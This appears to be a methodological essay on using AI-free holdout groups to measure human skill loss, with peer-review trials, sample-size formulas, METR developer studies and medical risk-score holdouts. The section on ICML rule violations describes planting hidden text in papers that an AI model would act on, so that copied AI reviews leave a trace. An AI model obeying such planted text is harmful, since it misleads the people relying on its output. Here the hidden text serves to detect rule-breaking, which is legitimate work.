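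Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but the reviewers still differ. Someone reviewing outside their field might turn to AI for help and also hesitate to give a low score such as a 3, but that person would have been lenient without AI too.

A randomised trial avoids this problem, and Kim and colleagues ran one at ICML. They took reviewers who were willing to work under either of the conference's two policies and randomly assigned them to one that allowed limited use of AI or one that allowed none. On 940 papers reviewed by both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a scale of 1 to 6, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. In a separate comparison that randomised papers, the whole distribution of average scores was nearly the same in both groups. If one group had been more lenient towards weak papers, low scores should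 have been rarer in that group.

This is better evidence than the observational study, but many reviewers ignored the rules, which shrinks any measured effect. In a survey of people who worked on the conference, 92% of reviewers who were allowed to use AI said they had used it, as did 23% of those who were not allowed to. If those figures hold for the trial, it rules out an average effect of AI use above about 0.1 points (0.071 ÷ 0.69). But an AI-text detector flagged 65% of reviews in one group and 52% in the other, and with that smaller gap, an effect as large as 0.55 points would remain possible (0.071 ÷ 0.13). The trial also tested AI as an aid to reading and polishing, so it does not show what happens when reviewers let AI judge the paper.

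Reviews written entirely by AI are different in kind. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7. That model is now old, but newer ones still seem to weigh papers differently from human reviewers. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers, each with one fully human and one fully AI-written review. The AI-written reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. They were more than twice as likely to include comments on reproducibility, while human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity. A conference that tracked only its average score would miss most of this change in what counts as a good paper.

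People who use AI don't necessarily move towards its verdicts, either. Sharma and colleagues also looked at metareviews, in which a senior researcher sums up the reviews and recommends a decision. Given the same scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the metareview showed signs of AI help. Yet when GPT-4o wrote metareviews by itself for 230 papers, it accepted only 19% of them, while the conference accepted 47%. An institution that looked only for growing agreement with the AI would have missed this leniency, so it also needs to track the approval rate.

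An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 should give cleaner evidence about reviews. NeurIPS randomly assigns each paper on a participating reviewer's list to one of three conditions: no AI, a language model with minimal guidance, or a language model with more structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, assess each review without knowing its condition. The conference logs everything reviewers type into its model and everything the model returns. As of early December 2026, the conference had not published results.

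The blind assessment and the logs are both worth copying. But the same reviewer may work with AI on one paper and without it on the next, so the experiment, like any task-level trial, can't show whether months of using AI have changed how reviewers judge papers. Only reviewers and authors who consent take part, so the results may not hold for others.

ICLR is trying a simpler method for its 2027 conference by requiring reviewers to file an initial report written without AI. The difference between that report and the final review would show how much each reviewer changed their views after getting help. If ICLR kept the initial reports, it could also see whether reviewers' unaided views change from year to year. To tell whether AI caused those changes, it would still need some reviewers who never use AI.

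### Who decides whether a change is bad

One view is that the earlier values are the standard, and the institution should correct any shift away from them that AI causes. Abdulhai and colleagues argue similarly that a writing tool should aim for the text the person would have produced with enough time and effort. On this view, the holdout's verdicts show what the ministry's exposed officials would have decided for themselves, and the 6-point difference is a distortion.

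The best argument for this view is that officials in the exposed group never decided to become more generous, and may not have noticed that they had. The public can hold a minister to account for grant policy, but not the company that trained the model. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders know little about how AI providers choose a model's settings, how often they change them, or what the combined effects are. A single change could shift the judgments of officials in hundreds of offices at once.

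The opposing view is that earlier values have no special authority, because they are only the ones people happened to hold when the software arrived. A ministry that had frozen its officials' views in 1960 would have preserved much prejudice against unmarried mothers. Peer review also has a record of bias and disagreement. King and Worthington (2026) describe that record in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, then report that AI reviews beat strong human ones on every measure they could construct. Li criticises this study for its choice of judges, and Li's own survey of the research found mixed results when authors or reviewers did the judging. But if King and Worthington are even partly right, reviewers who move away from their old habits may be improving. The leniency towards weak papers could also be a correction, since the only evidence that those papers were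 weak is a human reviewer's low score.

The second view is right that the holdout can't define what is good, and its members' views will also change over time. But the ministry has to act while people argue, and so far it has had authority to act only on the earlier values. It should therefore treat the 6 points as an unapproved change of policy until the people responsible for the grants have reviewed the affected cases without AI and endorsed or rejected the change.

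Neither group of officials should make that decision. The exposed group would judge the change by standards that the change may have produced, and the holdout would judge it as a departure from its own standards. It also isn't enough that staff feel comfortable with the tool, since most people felt comfortable with the biased autocomplete.

Both groups can still supply evidence. Suppose exposed officials say they approve more applications because the tool kept pointing out medical letters that they used to skim. The ministry could show those letters, without mentioning the tool, to holdout members who are about to leave the group. If the holdouts change their verdicts, the exposed officials have probably learned something. If the holdouts read the letters carefully and still refuse the applications, or if the exposed officials can't say why they now approve more, the ministry has much less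 reason to accept the change.

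## Deciding how many people to hold out and how often to test

The 6-point effect in the ministry example could easily be luck. If each group had ten officials, and each official judged 30 applications per round, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 5.7 points, almost as large as the effect. An institution should therefore work out how many people and test cases it needs before it holds anyone out.

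### Counting cases

Suppose a hospital wants to be able to notice a fall in detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, the size of the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂:

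cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The square brackets contain the variation between single cases. For the hospital, this gives:

7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820 cases per group

Small changes are expensive to detect because the formula squares the difference. A 3-point fall would take about 3,400 cases per group.

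### Allowing for the people behind the cases

The figure of 820 assumes that every case is independent of the others. But a doctor who finds a lot of growths this week will probably find a lot next week too, so 40 cases from one doctor tell the hospital less than one case from each of 40 doctors. To correct for this, the hospital multiplies the number of cases by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of cases per person and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. A ρ of 0.02 sounds negligible, but at an average detection rate of 28.4% it means that doctors' true rates have a standard deviation of about 6 points. With 40 cases each, the factor is 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78. The hospital now needs about 1,460 cases per group, which takes 37 people. Some of the formulas that Rutterford and colleagues list add one more to each group, because the normal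 curve is slightly too optimistic for small numbers.

The result depends heavily on ρ. With 40 cases each, the hospital would need 29 people per group if ρ were 0.01 and 61 if it were 0.05. It should estimate ρ from its own records if it can.

Giving each person more cases helps, but only up to a point (here ρ is again 0.02):

| Cases per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20 | 57 |
| 40 | 37 |
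| 100 | 25 |
| 200 | 21 |
| Unlimited | 17 |

With unlimited cases, the hospital would know each person's detection rate exactly. It would still need 17 people per group, because one group might have better doctors by chance.

With only five doctors held out, a hospital can therefore reliably notice only large changes. If five held-out and five exposed doctors handle 40 cases each, the hospital can reliably notice a fall in the detection rate of about 15 points, which would roughly halve it. It would notice a 6-point fall less than one time in five. Even if it compared the five held-out doctors with every exposed doctor in the country, it could reliably notice only falls of about 12 points or more.

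A large exposed group does help when the holdout is bigger. If the hospital can test 200 exposed doctors, it needs 22 in the holdout instead of the 37 it would need with equal groups. Equal groups need the fewest people in total, but the exposed doctors would be using AI anyway, so testing is their only added cost.

Scores from before the rollout can help even more. Rutterford and colleagues describe adjusting for them as arguably the strongest way to reduce ρ, because much of the difference between two people is already there before either uses AI. If everyone handles 200 cases before the rollout and 200 afterwards, a hospital that compares the changes in score needs about 9 people per group instead of 21. This assumes that only AI would change how doctors' detection rates compare with one another. With only 40 cases each time, subtracting the earlier score from the later one would require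 about 42 people, slightly more than the original 37, because the earlier score adds its own chance error. A statistical model that gives the earlier score less weight when it is noisy avoids this problem.

### What one test of error-finding can show

When the task is to find errors, the hospital can score reviewers with the sensitivity index d′, which accounts for both hits and false alarms. In Gan and Gan's illustration, one organisation's staff find 50% of errors without their tool and flag 5% of sound items, so their d′ is z(50%) − z(5%) = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. If they became more suspicious and flagged 20% of sound items, they would find 78.9% of errors, but their d′ would still be 1.645. A manager who looked only at the hit rate would report a 29-point improvement, even though the staff had become no better at telling good work from bad.

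A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures this d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.645 ± 0.49, or about 1.16 to 2.13. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a reviewer who finds 50% of the errors on the test might therefore have a true detection rate as low as 31% or as high as 69%.

Adding sound cases is often the most efficient way to narrow this range. When reviewers flag only 5% of sound cases, a set of 100 produces only about five false alarms from which to estimate the false-alarm rate. Gan and Gan calculate that using 400 sound cases would cut the standard error to 0.16 and narrow the range to about 37–63%. Using 400 faulty cases and 100 sound ones would cut the standard error only to about 0.22.

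Even the 200-case test is good enough for some decisions. If a hospital required its reviewers to find 90% of errors at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a d′ of 2.93, about five standard errors above 1.645. One test would show that they fell far short, but not whether they had become slightly worse since last quarter.

### How often to test

Gan and Gan measure skill as d′² minus a baseline of 0.25, the level of people untrained in the task. The staff in the illustration have a d′² of 2.71, so their skill is 2.46. If they neither practise nor train, they lose 15% of it, or 0.37, in the first period, and their detection rate falls from 50% to about 45%. But one 200-case test measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8, more than twice the loss.

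If everyone loses skill at the same rate, the hospital would have to test roughly 70 people at the start and end of a quarter to have an 80% chance of noticing the loss. If the tests were a year apart, six people would be enough, because the detection rate would have fallen to about 34%. To compare the exposed group's change with the holdout's, the hospital would need about twice as many people in each group, because the holdout's scores contain chance error too.

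Waiting longer before the final test also improves the estimate more than adding tests in between. Suppose skill falls at a steady rate, and the hospital wants to estimate that rate over two years. Testing every quarter takes nine tests per person instead of two, but improves the estimate only as much as having 1.9 times as many people would. Giving just two tests, four years apart instead of two, improves it as much as having four times as many people.

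Tests in between are still useful, because a hospital should not wait four years to discover a sudden collapse. They also help when people leave, since a reviewer who is tested yearly and resigns after eighteen months has already taken two tests, which is enough to estimate a rate of change. *Sample Size Determination for Comparing Slopes in Cluster Randomized Trials* (Wang, Zhang and Ahn, 2026) derives the number of groups needed to compare rates of change between two arms of a trial, allowing for missing results. For a given amount of missing data, permanent departures usually raise that number more than occasional missed tests.

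For most institutions, one large test a year is therefore probably better than a short quiz every month. New recruits are the main exception, because their skill changes fastest.

### Estimating how fast skill fades

Repeated tests can also show how much practice people need. Gan and Gan use this relation:

skill at next test = q × skill at this test + what practice and training added

Here q is the share of skill that survives from one test to the next. The institution estimates it by regression, finding the line that best predicts people's later scores from their earlier scores and records of practice and training. If q is 0.85 per quarter, practice has to add about 0.37 each quarter to keep skill at 2.46. An institution that tests once a year will estimate 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52, and has to take the fourth root to get the quarterly figure.

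Noisy scores make skill seem to fade faster than it does. Some of the people with the best first scores were lucky, and they will tend to score lower next time even if they have forgotten nothing. Some of those with the worst scores were unlucky and will tend to seem to improve. Later scores are therefore less closely related to earlier scores than later skill is to earlier skill, which pushes the estimate of q towards zero.

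Suppose the true q is 0.85, people's true skill has a standard deviation of 0.8, and so does the chance error in the test. Both variances are then 0.8² = 0.64, and, leaving practice aside, the regression gives:

0.85 × 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.64) ≈ 0.43

The institution would conclude that people lose 57% of their skill every quarter, when they really lose 15%.

Splitting the test in half corrects this:

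1. Divide the first test's cases at random into halves A and B, and score each person separately on each half.
2. Calculate the covariance between the half-B scores and the later scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together.
3. Calculate the covariance between the half-A and half-B scores.
4. Divide the first covariance by the second.

Luck on half A is unrelated to luck on half B or on the later test, so it drops out of both covariances on average. In the example, the estimate becomes (0.85 × 0.64) ÷ 0.64 = 0.85. The correction removes the bias but leaves the estimate imprecise, so it needs many people or several rounds of tests to work well.

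The records of practice matter as much as the scores. Without them, skill that people kept up through practice will look like skill that lasts without practice. Even with good records, the people who practise most may be the ones who would have improved anyway, which is a reason to assign some extra practice at random.

### Holdout sets for medical risk scores

Statisticians have worked out the best size for a different kind of holdout, a group of patients whose doctors don't see a computer's prediction. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) study ASPRE, a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors can give aspirin to women at high risk.

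A useful score spoils the data its developers need to update it. In a deliberately exaggerated example from the paper, a group of women would have a 60% risk without the score. The score identifies them, almost all of them get aspirin, and their risk drops to 2%. If the developers then refit the score to recent records, it will rate these women as low-risk. Doctors will stop worrying about them, and their risk will rise to perhaps 70%, which is higher than it would have been without the score.

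To avoid this, the developers can randomly choose some women whose doctors get no score and treat them as they otherwise would, then refit the score to those women's records. Each woman held out loses the benefit of the score, but a larger holdout makes the next version more accurate for everyone else. If n of N women are held out, then:

total harm = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average harm to a woman without a score, and k₂(n) is the average harm to a woman whose score comes from n held-out records. As n grows, k₂(n) falls by less and less, so at some point holding out another woman does more harm than good.

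For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate that the best holdout is 12,684 women, or about 3%. The risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% in the holdout and 2.034% for women with the updated score, which means about 41 extra cases among the women held out, but about 1,240 fewer cases overall than if nobody had a score. The researchers did not have the original ASPRE records, so they used artificial data designed to resemble them. The exact size matters little here, because a 2023 preprint of the paper put the best size at 10,271 and the expected total number of cases differed by only five.

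The paper also shows how the harm grows with the population. Compared with a perfect score, three things cause extra harm, in proportion to these quantities:

- n ÷ δ, for the women held out, where δ is the time between updates and n is now the number held out for each update
- N ÷ n, for errors in the score, which shrink as the developers get more records
- N × δ, for the ageing of the score between updates, as the population and its risks change

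If the developers update on a fixed schedule, they can control only the first two quantities. The best n then grows in proportion to √N, while the harm from ageing still grows in proportion to N. If they also update more often as N grows, they can make n proportional to N^(1/3) and δ proportional to N^(−1/3), which makes each of the three quantities proportional to N^(2/3). With eight times as many patients, they would hold out twice as many per update and update twice as often, and the total extra harm would be four times as large, not eight times.

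By contrast, if the developers never update the score, or if they refit it to patients whose treatment it influenced, the extra harm grows at least in proportion to N. These results assume that risks change gradually and unpredictably, that the score's squared error is proportional to 1/n, and that harm rises with that error.

### What carries over to people

The basic trade-off also applies to staff. Each person added to a holdout costs about as much as the last but adds less information, so a large institution can hold out a smaller share of its staff than a small one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also recommend erring on the large side, because making a holdout too small can do more damage than making it too large by the same amount. This is good advice for staff too, since people in a holdout too small to detect anything still have to work without the tool.

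The N^(2/3) result is of little use to a department with 40 reviewers, which has to rely on the same few people for years. It describes very large populations, where developers can hold out thousands of new patients for each update.

Every later patient gets a better prediction when developers refit a score to better data, but a hospital that learns its reviewers have lost 8 points of skill helps nobody until it acts. If no result would lead managers to act, the best holdout size is zero.

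Spillover is also a much bigger problem for a staff holdout. Doctors may learn which patients the score usually flags and apply that knowledge to patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried about this, because a lasting change becomes part of the ordinary practice that the next score has to reflect. But in a holdout meant to measure human judgment, spillover would hide part of the effect the institution wants to find.

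Sometimes withholding help would cause too much harm to allow any holdout in live work. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two scores. One estimates a Scottish patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year, and withholding it from a family doctor is unlikely to cause immediate harm. The other recalculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and they consider withholding it a gross violation of research ethics. A hospital should instead test staff on past or simulated cases to find out whether they can still recognise sepsis without the score.

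### Options for small institutions

A department with twelve reviewers cannot get 37 people per group, but it can pool its results with other departments. If eight hospitals each hold out five people, their combined holdout is 40. The hospitals need to use the same test and preferably the same version of the tool, and each should choose its holdout at random from its own staff. Assigning whole hospitals to work with or without AI would add another layer of clustering, because hospitals differ from one another, and the size of that clustering can be very hard to guess. *Practical health co-operation*, the plan for a trial that had only 14 clinics to randomise, shows how much the guess matters. The trial needed 855 patients per group before correcting for clustering. Plausible values of ρ ran from 0.001 to 0.08, so with 150 patients per clinic, the corrected figure could be anywhere from about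 980 to 11,000.

If pooling is impossible, the department can give each person more cases, ideally both before and after the rollout. Past cases with known answers work well because reviewers can work through 200 of them without delaying any patient's treatment.

Another option is rotation, in which half the reviewers spend a year without AI while the other half use it, and then they swap. Everyone takes an unaided test at the end of each year. This compares each person with themselves, so lasting differences between people cancel out. With 40 cases per test, 21 people in total could reveal a 6-point difference, compared with 74 in two separate groups. The figure of 21 assumes that a year is long enough for people to regain what they lost, and that everyone loses about the same amount. If skills return slowly, rotation will understate the loss. It also cannot measure never-skilling, because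 every recruit spends some time learning without AI.

Finally, a small institution can choose a threshold for action that suits its size. Suppose twelve held-out and twelve exposed doctors handle 100 cases each, with a ρ of 0.02. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points. The table compares the usual 5% significance level with a lower threshold:

| Act if the exposed group is behind by | Chance of acting if there is no loss | Chance of missing a true 6-point loss |
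|---|---|---|
| 6.2 points (5% level) | 2.5% | 53% |
| 3 points | 17% | 16% |

The first threshold suits a researcher who wants to avoid a false claim, but a hospital that used it would miss a 6-point loss more than half the time. If the hospital would respond by adding two days of practice a month, acting unnecessarily does little harm, so a 3-point threshold is better. If it would respond by withdrawing the tool, it should set a higher threshold or collect more data first.

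The hospital should write down the threshold and the response before it sees any results. Otherwise a manager who likes the tool can see a 4-point gap and then set the threshold at 5.

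## Keeping the group free of AI

The sample sizes in the last section assume that everyone in the holdout works without AI. But people may refuse to join, members may use AI in secret, and even those who follow the rules may encounter AI through colleagues, documents and software.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials of AI in software development, and refusals badly damaged the second. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly chose which ones allowed AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them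 20% of their time. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

Even in that trial, at least one developer left tasks off the list if they felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*).

By the second trial, which began in August 2025, this had become common. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call its data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Of the developers they surveyed, 30% to 50% withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another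 finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

The estimates from the two trials are:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR (2026) thinks AI probably saved more time than these estimates, because the missing people and tasks are the ones AI would have helped most. A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports this. AI made developers 6% faster across the whole sample and 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. The reanalysis can't show how large the bias is, because the withheld tasks aren't in the data.

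Lower pay could also explain the refusals, since METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed. Pay fell while the tools were improving, so the trial can't separate the two causes. An institution could learn more by offering randomly chosen staff different payments to join a group working without AI and recording who accepts.

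The payment might have to be large. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, since the question was hypothetical, the answers varied greatly, and an AI model had estimated the salaries. It suggests making the question real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

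### What METR did next

After the second trial, METR listed six ways to continue the research:

- Run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.
- Study records of how developers use AI in their ordinary work.
- Write better questionnaires.
- Give every developer the same task, with or without AI.
- Test what AI agents can do by themselves.
- Assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none.

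The last option is closest to an unassisted holdout. It would stop developers from withholding single tasks, but METR expects more of them would refuse to take part. It would also need more people to detect the same effect.

METR has since tried a fixed task, but without asking anyone to give up AI. In its pilot study from November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older model Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

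METR also spent 11 weeks this autumn assessing whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

These are sensible ways to study how much AI speeds up work, but neither can show what people can still do alone. An institution that wants to measure unaided ability can't replace its holdout with a group that uses last year's model.

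### Asking for consent before assigning people

METR let developers choose their own tasks, but an employer can assign them. A hospital, for example, can take cases from the ordinary queue and use fixed test cases, so its reviewers can't hold back the ones they dread.

The hospital still needs participants' consent, and should ask for it before assigning anyone to a group. If it picks the group without AI at random and then lets people refuse, the heaviest AI users will tend to move to the group with AI, and the two groups will no longer be alike. The hospital can keep the comparison fair by first asking who would accept either group and randomising only those people, but the comparison will then cover fewer people.

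Suppose 10 of the hospital's 40 reviewers refuse to join the AI-free group, and using AI would lower their unaided detection rate by 14 points and the other 30 reviewers' rate by 6. The average loss across all 40 would be 8 points, but a comparison among the 30 willing reviewers would show a loss of only 6. The hospital should therefore report how many people refused, and give them the same unaided tests before and after the rollout. If their scores fall much further than those of the other AI users, the 6-point figure is probably too low for the department as a whole.

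### When members use AI anyway

In 2026, the ICML conference asked reviewers for consent first, and many still broke the rule they had accepted. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains why the organisers replaced the 2025 ban on AI in reviewing with the two policies described earlier, one prohibiting AI and one allowing limited use. In a small survey, about 40% of reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. The organisers also asked reviewers whether they would obey a ban they disliked, and concluded that violations would be "non-negligible, but not rampant".

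ICML's rules let authors insist on reviewers who worked without AI, but any of those authors who also reviewed papers had to be willing to work without AI too.

About half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy. The random assignment described earlier covered the 1,920 of them whose assigned papers all allowed AI, requiring 1,008 to work without it and letting 912 use it. Among the papers whose authors allowed AI, the organisers also moved a random 10% to the no-AI policy. Kim and colleagues published the comparison in September 2026. Besides the nearly identical scores described earlier, they found that the conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others.

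To catch violations, the organisers hid text in the papers that people would not see but that an AI model would probably act on, leaving a recognisable trace in its output. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports 795 violating reviews by 506 people. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers that 398 of these people had submitted. Fifty-one reviewers had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

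The check almost never accuses an innocent person. A human looked at every flagged review, and the organisers put the chance of even one false match among all the no-AI reviews at 1 in 10,000. But Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it was easy to get around and may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who copied an AI model's output straight into their review. The survey and the AI-text detector mentioned earlier suggest that far more people used AI:

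| Method | Under the no-AI policy | Under the policy that permitted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text (share of reviews) | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Anonymous survey (share of reviewers who said they used AI) | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| AI-text detector (share of sampled reviews it did not class as human-written) | 52% | 65% |

The hidden text flagged only 2.9% of reviews (right-hand column) from a group in which more than 90% of people said they had used AI. If a hospital used a similar check and caught 1% of its holdout using AI, it could not conclude that the other 99% had avoided it.

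The true rate at ICML is uncertain. The detector makes mistakes, so 52% may be too high. The survey figure of 22.5% is probably too low, because some people will not admit to breaking a rule even anonymously, and the organisers did not survey those they had already caught. A check with almost no false alarms is suitable for disciplining people, but an anonymous survey is better for estimating how many people use AI.

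METR had less trouble with secret use. In its first trial, Becker and colleagues found 3 cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings, or about 6%. The developers were paid well and knew they were being recorded. Most employers would probably get results closer to ICML's. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees said they used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and more than half said they had hidden their AI use.

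### Why people break the rule

The reviewers who admitted inappropriate use of AI mostly blamed a heavy workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what was allowed. ICML displayed each reviewer's policy next to every assigned paper, but when Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers about two months after the reviewing ended, almost 10% said they were unsure which policy they had been under, though some may have known and been reluctant to say.

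A group working without AI will be under constant pressure to cheat if it has to match the output of colleagues who use AI. The hospital should give the group fewer cases and show its members worked examples of what they may and may not do.

In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI, mostly from universities and independent research institutes. One pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug unless the researchers give it to them, whereas almost anyone can open a chatbot. The interviewees proposed other remedies, including restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and an "amnesty" after the study in which people can admit without penalty that they used AI. Several thought that good incentives mattered more than surveillance.

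These are practitioners' suggestions, and the paper does not test which of them work. Locked laptops don't stop people from using AI on their phones. Paskov and colleagues note that rewarding good performance makes a trial more realistic but gives people without AI a reason to cheat. It would be safer to pay holdout members for taking part rather than for their scores.

### What secret use does to the result

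Suppose reviewers who use AI catch 70% of faulty plans when the hospital tests them without it, and reviewers who really never use it catch 80%. The true difference is 10 points. If 30% of the holdout secretly uses AI and loses just as much skill as the exposed group, the holdout's average is:

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 77%

The hospital will see a difference of 7 points. More generally:

observed difference = true difference × (share of exposed group using AI − share of holdout using AI)

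If everyone in the exposed group uses AI, the hospital can divide the observed 7 points by 0.7 (1 − 0.3) to recover the true 10.

Dividing by 0.7 assumes that secret use reduces people's skill as much as open use does, and that being in the holdout affects scores only by changing how much people use AI. The first assumption will often be wrong, because someone who has to hide their use may use AI only for the occasional difficult plan. If secret users lose 4 points instead of 10, the holdout's average is 78.8% and the observed difference is 8.8 points. Dividing by 0.7 then gives 12.6 points, which is higher than the true loss of 10.

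The correction also depends on a good estimate of secret use. In the earlier ICML calculation, the divisor was 0.69 with the survey figures and 0.13 with the detector's, so the corrected difference was either about 1.4 times or almost eight times the observed one. The hospital should publish both the observed and corrected differences so readers can see how much of the result comes from the correction.

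It is better to keep everyone in the group to which the hospital assigned them and then apply the correction than to drop the people who cheated, which some of the practitioners suggest. The reviewers who find the work hardest may be the most likely to cheat. Suppose the 30% who use AI in secret would have scored 73% without it, and the rest score 83%. Without cheating, the holdout would have averaged 80%, 10 points above the exposed group's 70%. If the hospital removes the cheats, the holdout averages 83%, and the difference grows to 13 points.

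No correction restores the lost precision. Shrinking the difference to 70% of its true size roughly doubles the number of people needed (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2). In the last section's example, the hospital would need about 75 people per group instead of 37.

### How AI reaches people who follow the rules

A holdout member can obey every rule and still absorb a good deal from AI. There are at least four routes:

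- Colleagues: an AI user mentions over lunch that the tool always checks the dose to the bladder first, and the holdout member starts doing the same.
- Documents: a planner who works without the planning tool gets a referral letter that AI summarised, or a scan on which other software has already outlined the tumour.
- Search results: an official looks up a benefit rule and finds an AI-written answer above the links.
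- Software with AI built in: an update to the word processor starts to suggest whole sentences.

The dilution formula cannot correct for this spillover, because everyone in the holdout may be slightly affected and there is no separate set of cheats to count. The hospital can at least compare members who share an office with AI users to members who don't, as in the ministry example. The comparison is more reliable if the hospital assigns offices at random. If the separated members catch 79% of faulty plans and those who sit among AI users catch 76%, sharing an office has lowered scores by about 3 points. The total effect of spillover could be larger, since the separated members still read the same documents and use the same software.

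Spillover can also make the groups less alike. If AI users start bringing their difficult plans to the one person in the office who still works by hand, that person will get more practice than anyone had before the rollout. The comparison would then exaggerate how much skill the AI users have lost.

Practitioners suggested putting the two groups on different schedules or recruiting people who are unlikely to meet. This is easier in a short experiment than in a workplace. Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off in which short, tightly controlled trials keep AI out but don't resemble real work, while long, realistic ones let it in. Keeping AI out is therefore especially hard in a holdout that runs for a year or more in a working department. Separation can also bias the comparison, because a team with its own office, manager and stream of patients may differ from the exposed group for reasons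 unrelated to AI. The hospital should at least send both teams cases from the same queue.

For documents, the most practical step is to control which ones the test uses. If the cases date from before the institution adopted AI, or people have since written them without it, nobody judges AI-written material during the test, though this doesn't undo the effects of having read such material for a year.

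### Deciding what "unassisted" allows

One practitioner said that the comparison group in any trial has some technology, so the effect of AI is "always relative to something". Programmers, for example, had simple autocomplete long before they had AI assistants. Some of the trials that Paskov and colleagues discuss allowed the comparison group only basic web searches, while others gave it human experts or other software.

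In its first trial, METR banned autocomplete only if it used a language model. It allowed search engines, though Becker and colleagues note that these sometimes use AI. ICML's no-AI policy made an exception for "inadvertent use" of AI in web search and in spelling and grammar checkers. Both exceptions are practical, but they mean that neither group was strictly free of AI.

An institution should ban whatever does part of the work it wants to measure. A tool that rewrites sentences hardly matters in a test of radiation planning, but it could change the reasons officials give for refusing a grant. For the ministry's hardship grants, the rules could look like this, from least to most help:

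| Tool | Holdout rule |
|---|---|
| Spell-checker that corrects single words, calculator | Allowed |
| Autocomplete that finishes words or phrases | Allowed if it does not use a language model |
| Web search | Allowed with AI-written answers switched off |
| Grammar tool that rewrites sentences | Banned |
| AI summary of an application | Banned |
| Chatbot that answers questions about the rules | Banned |
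| Tool that recommends or drafts a decision | Banned |
| Agent that handles the application from start to finish | Banned |

The first three rows involve judgment, and another ministry might reasonably decide them differently. It matters more that members, managers and anyone who reads the results know what is allowed.

The definition also needs a date, because a product can change while keeping its name. ICML's exception covers tools "that are not traditionally LLM-based", so a grammar checker might still qualify even if its maker rebuilt it around a large language model (LLM) last month. The ministry should therefore write "unassisted, as of 1 January 2027", list the permitted products with their versions and settings, and check the list after every software update. It should also record the date of any change to the list, so that a later jump in scores isn't mistaken for a change in skill.

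### A checklist

An institution that sets up a holdout should settle the following before the first person joins:

- Consent: ask who would accept either group, then assign only those people at random. Tell them how long the period lasts and what the institution will monitor. Record how many refuse.
- Pay: compensate members for the inconvenience at a flat rate, with no bonus for output or test scores. Reduce their caseload to what people can do without AI.
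- Locked tools: give members computers with AI features switched off and AI websites blocked. For formal tests, use a supervised room without phones.
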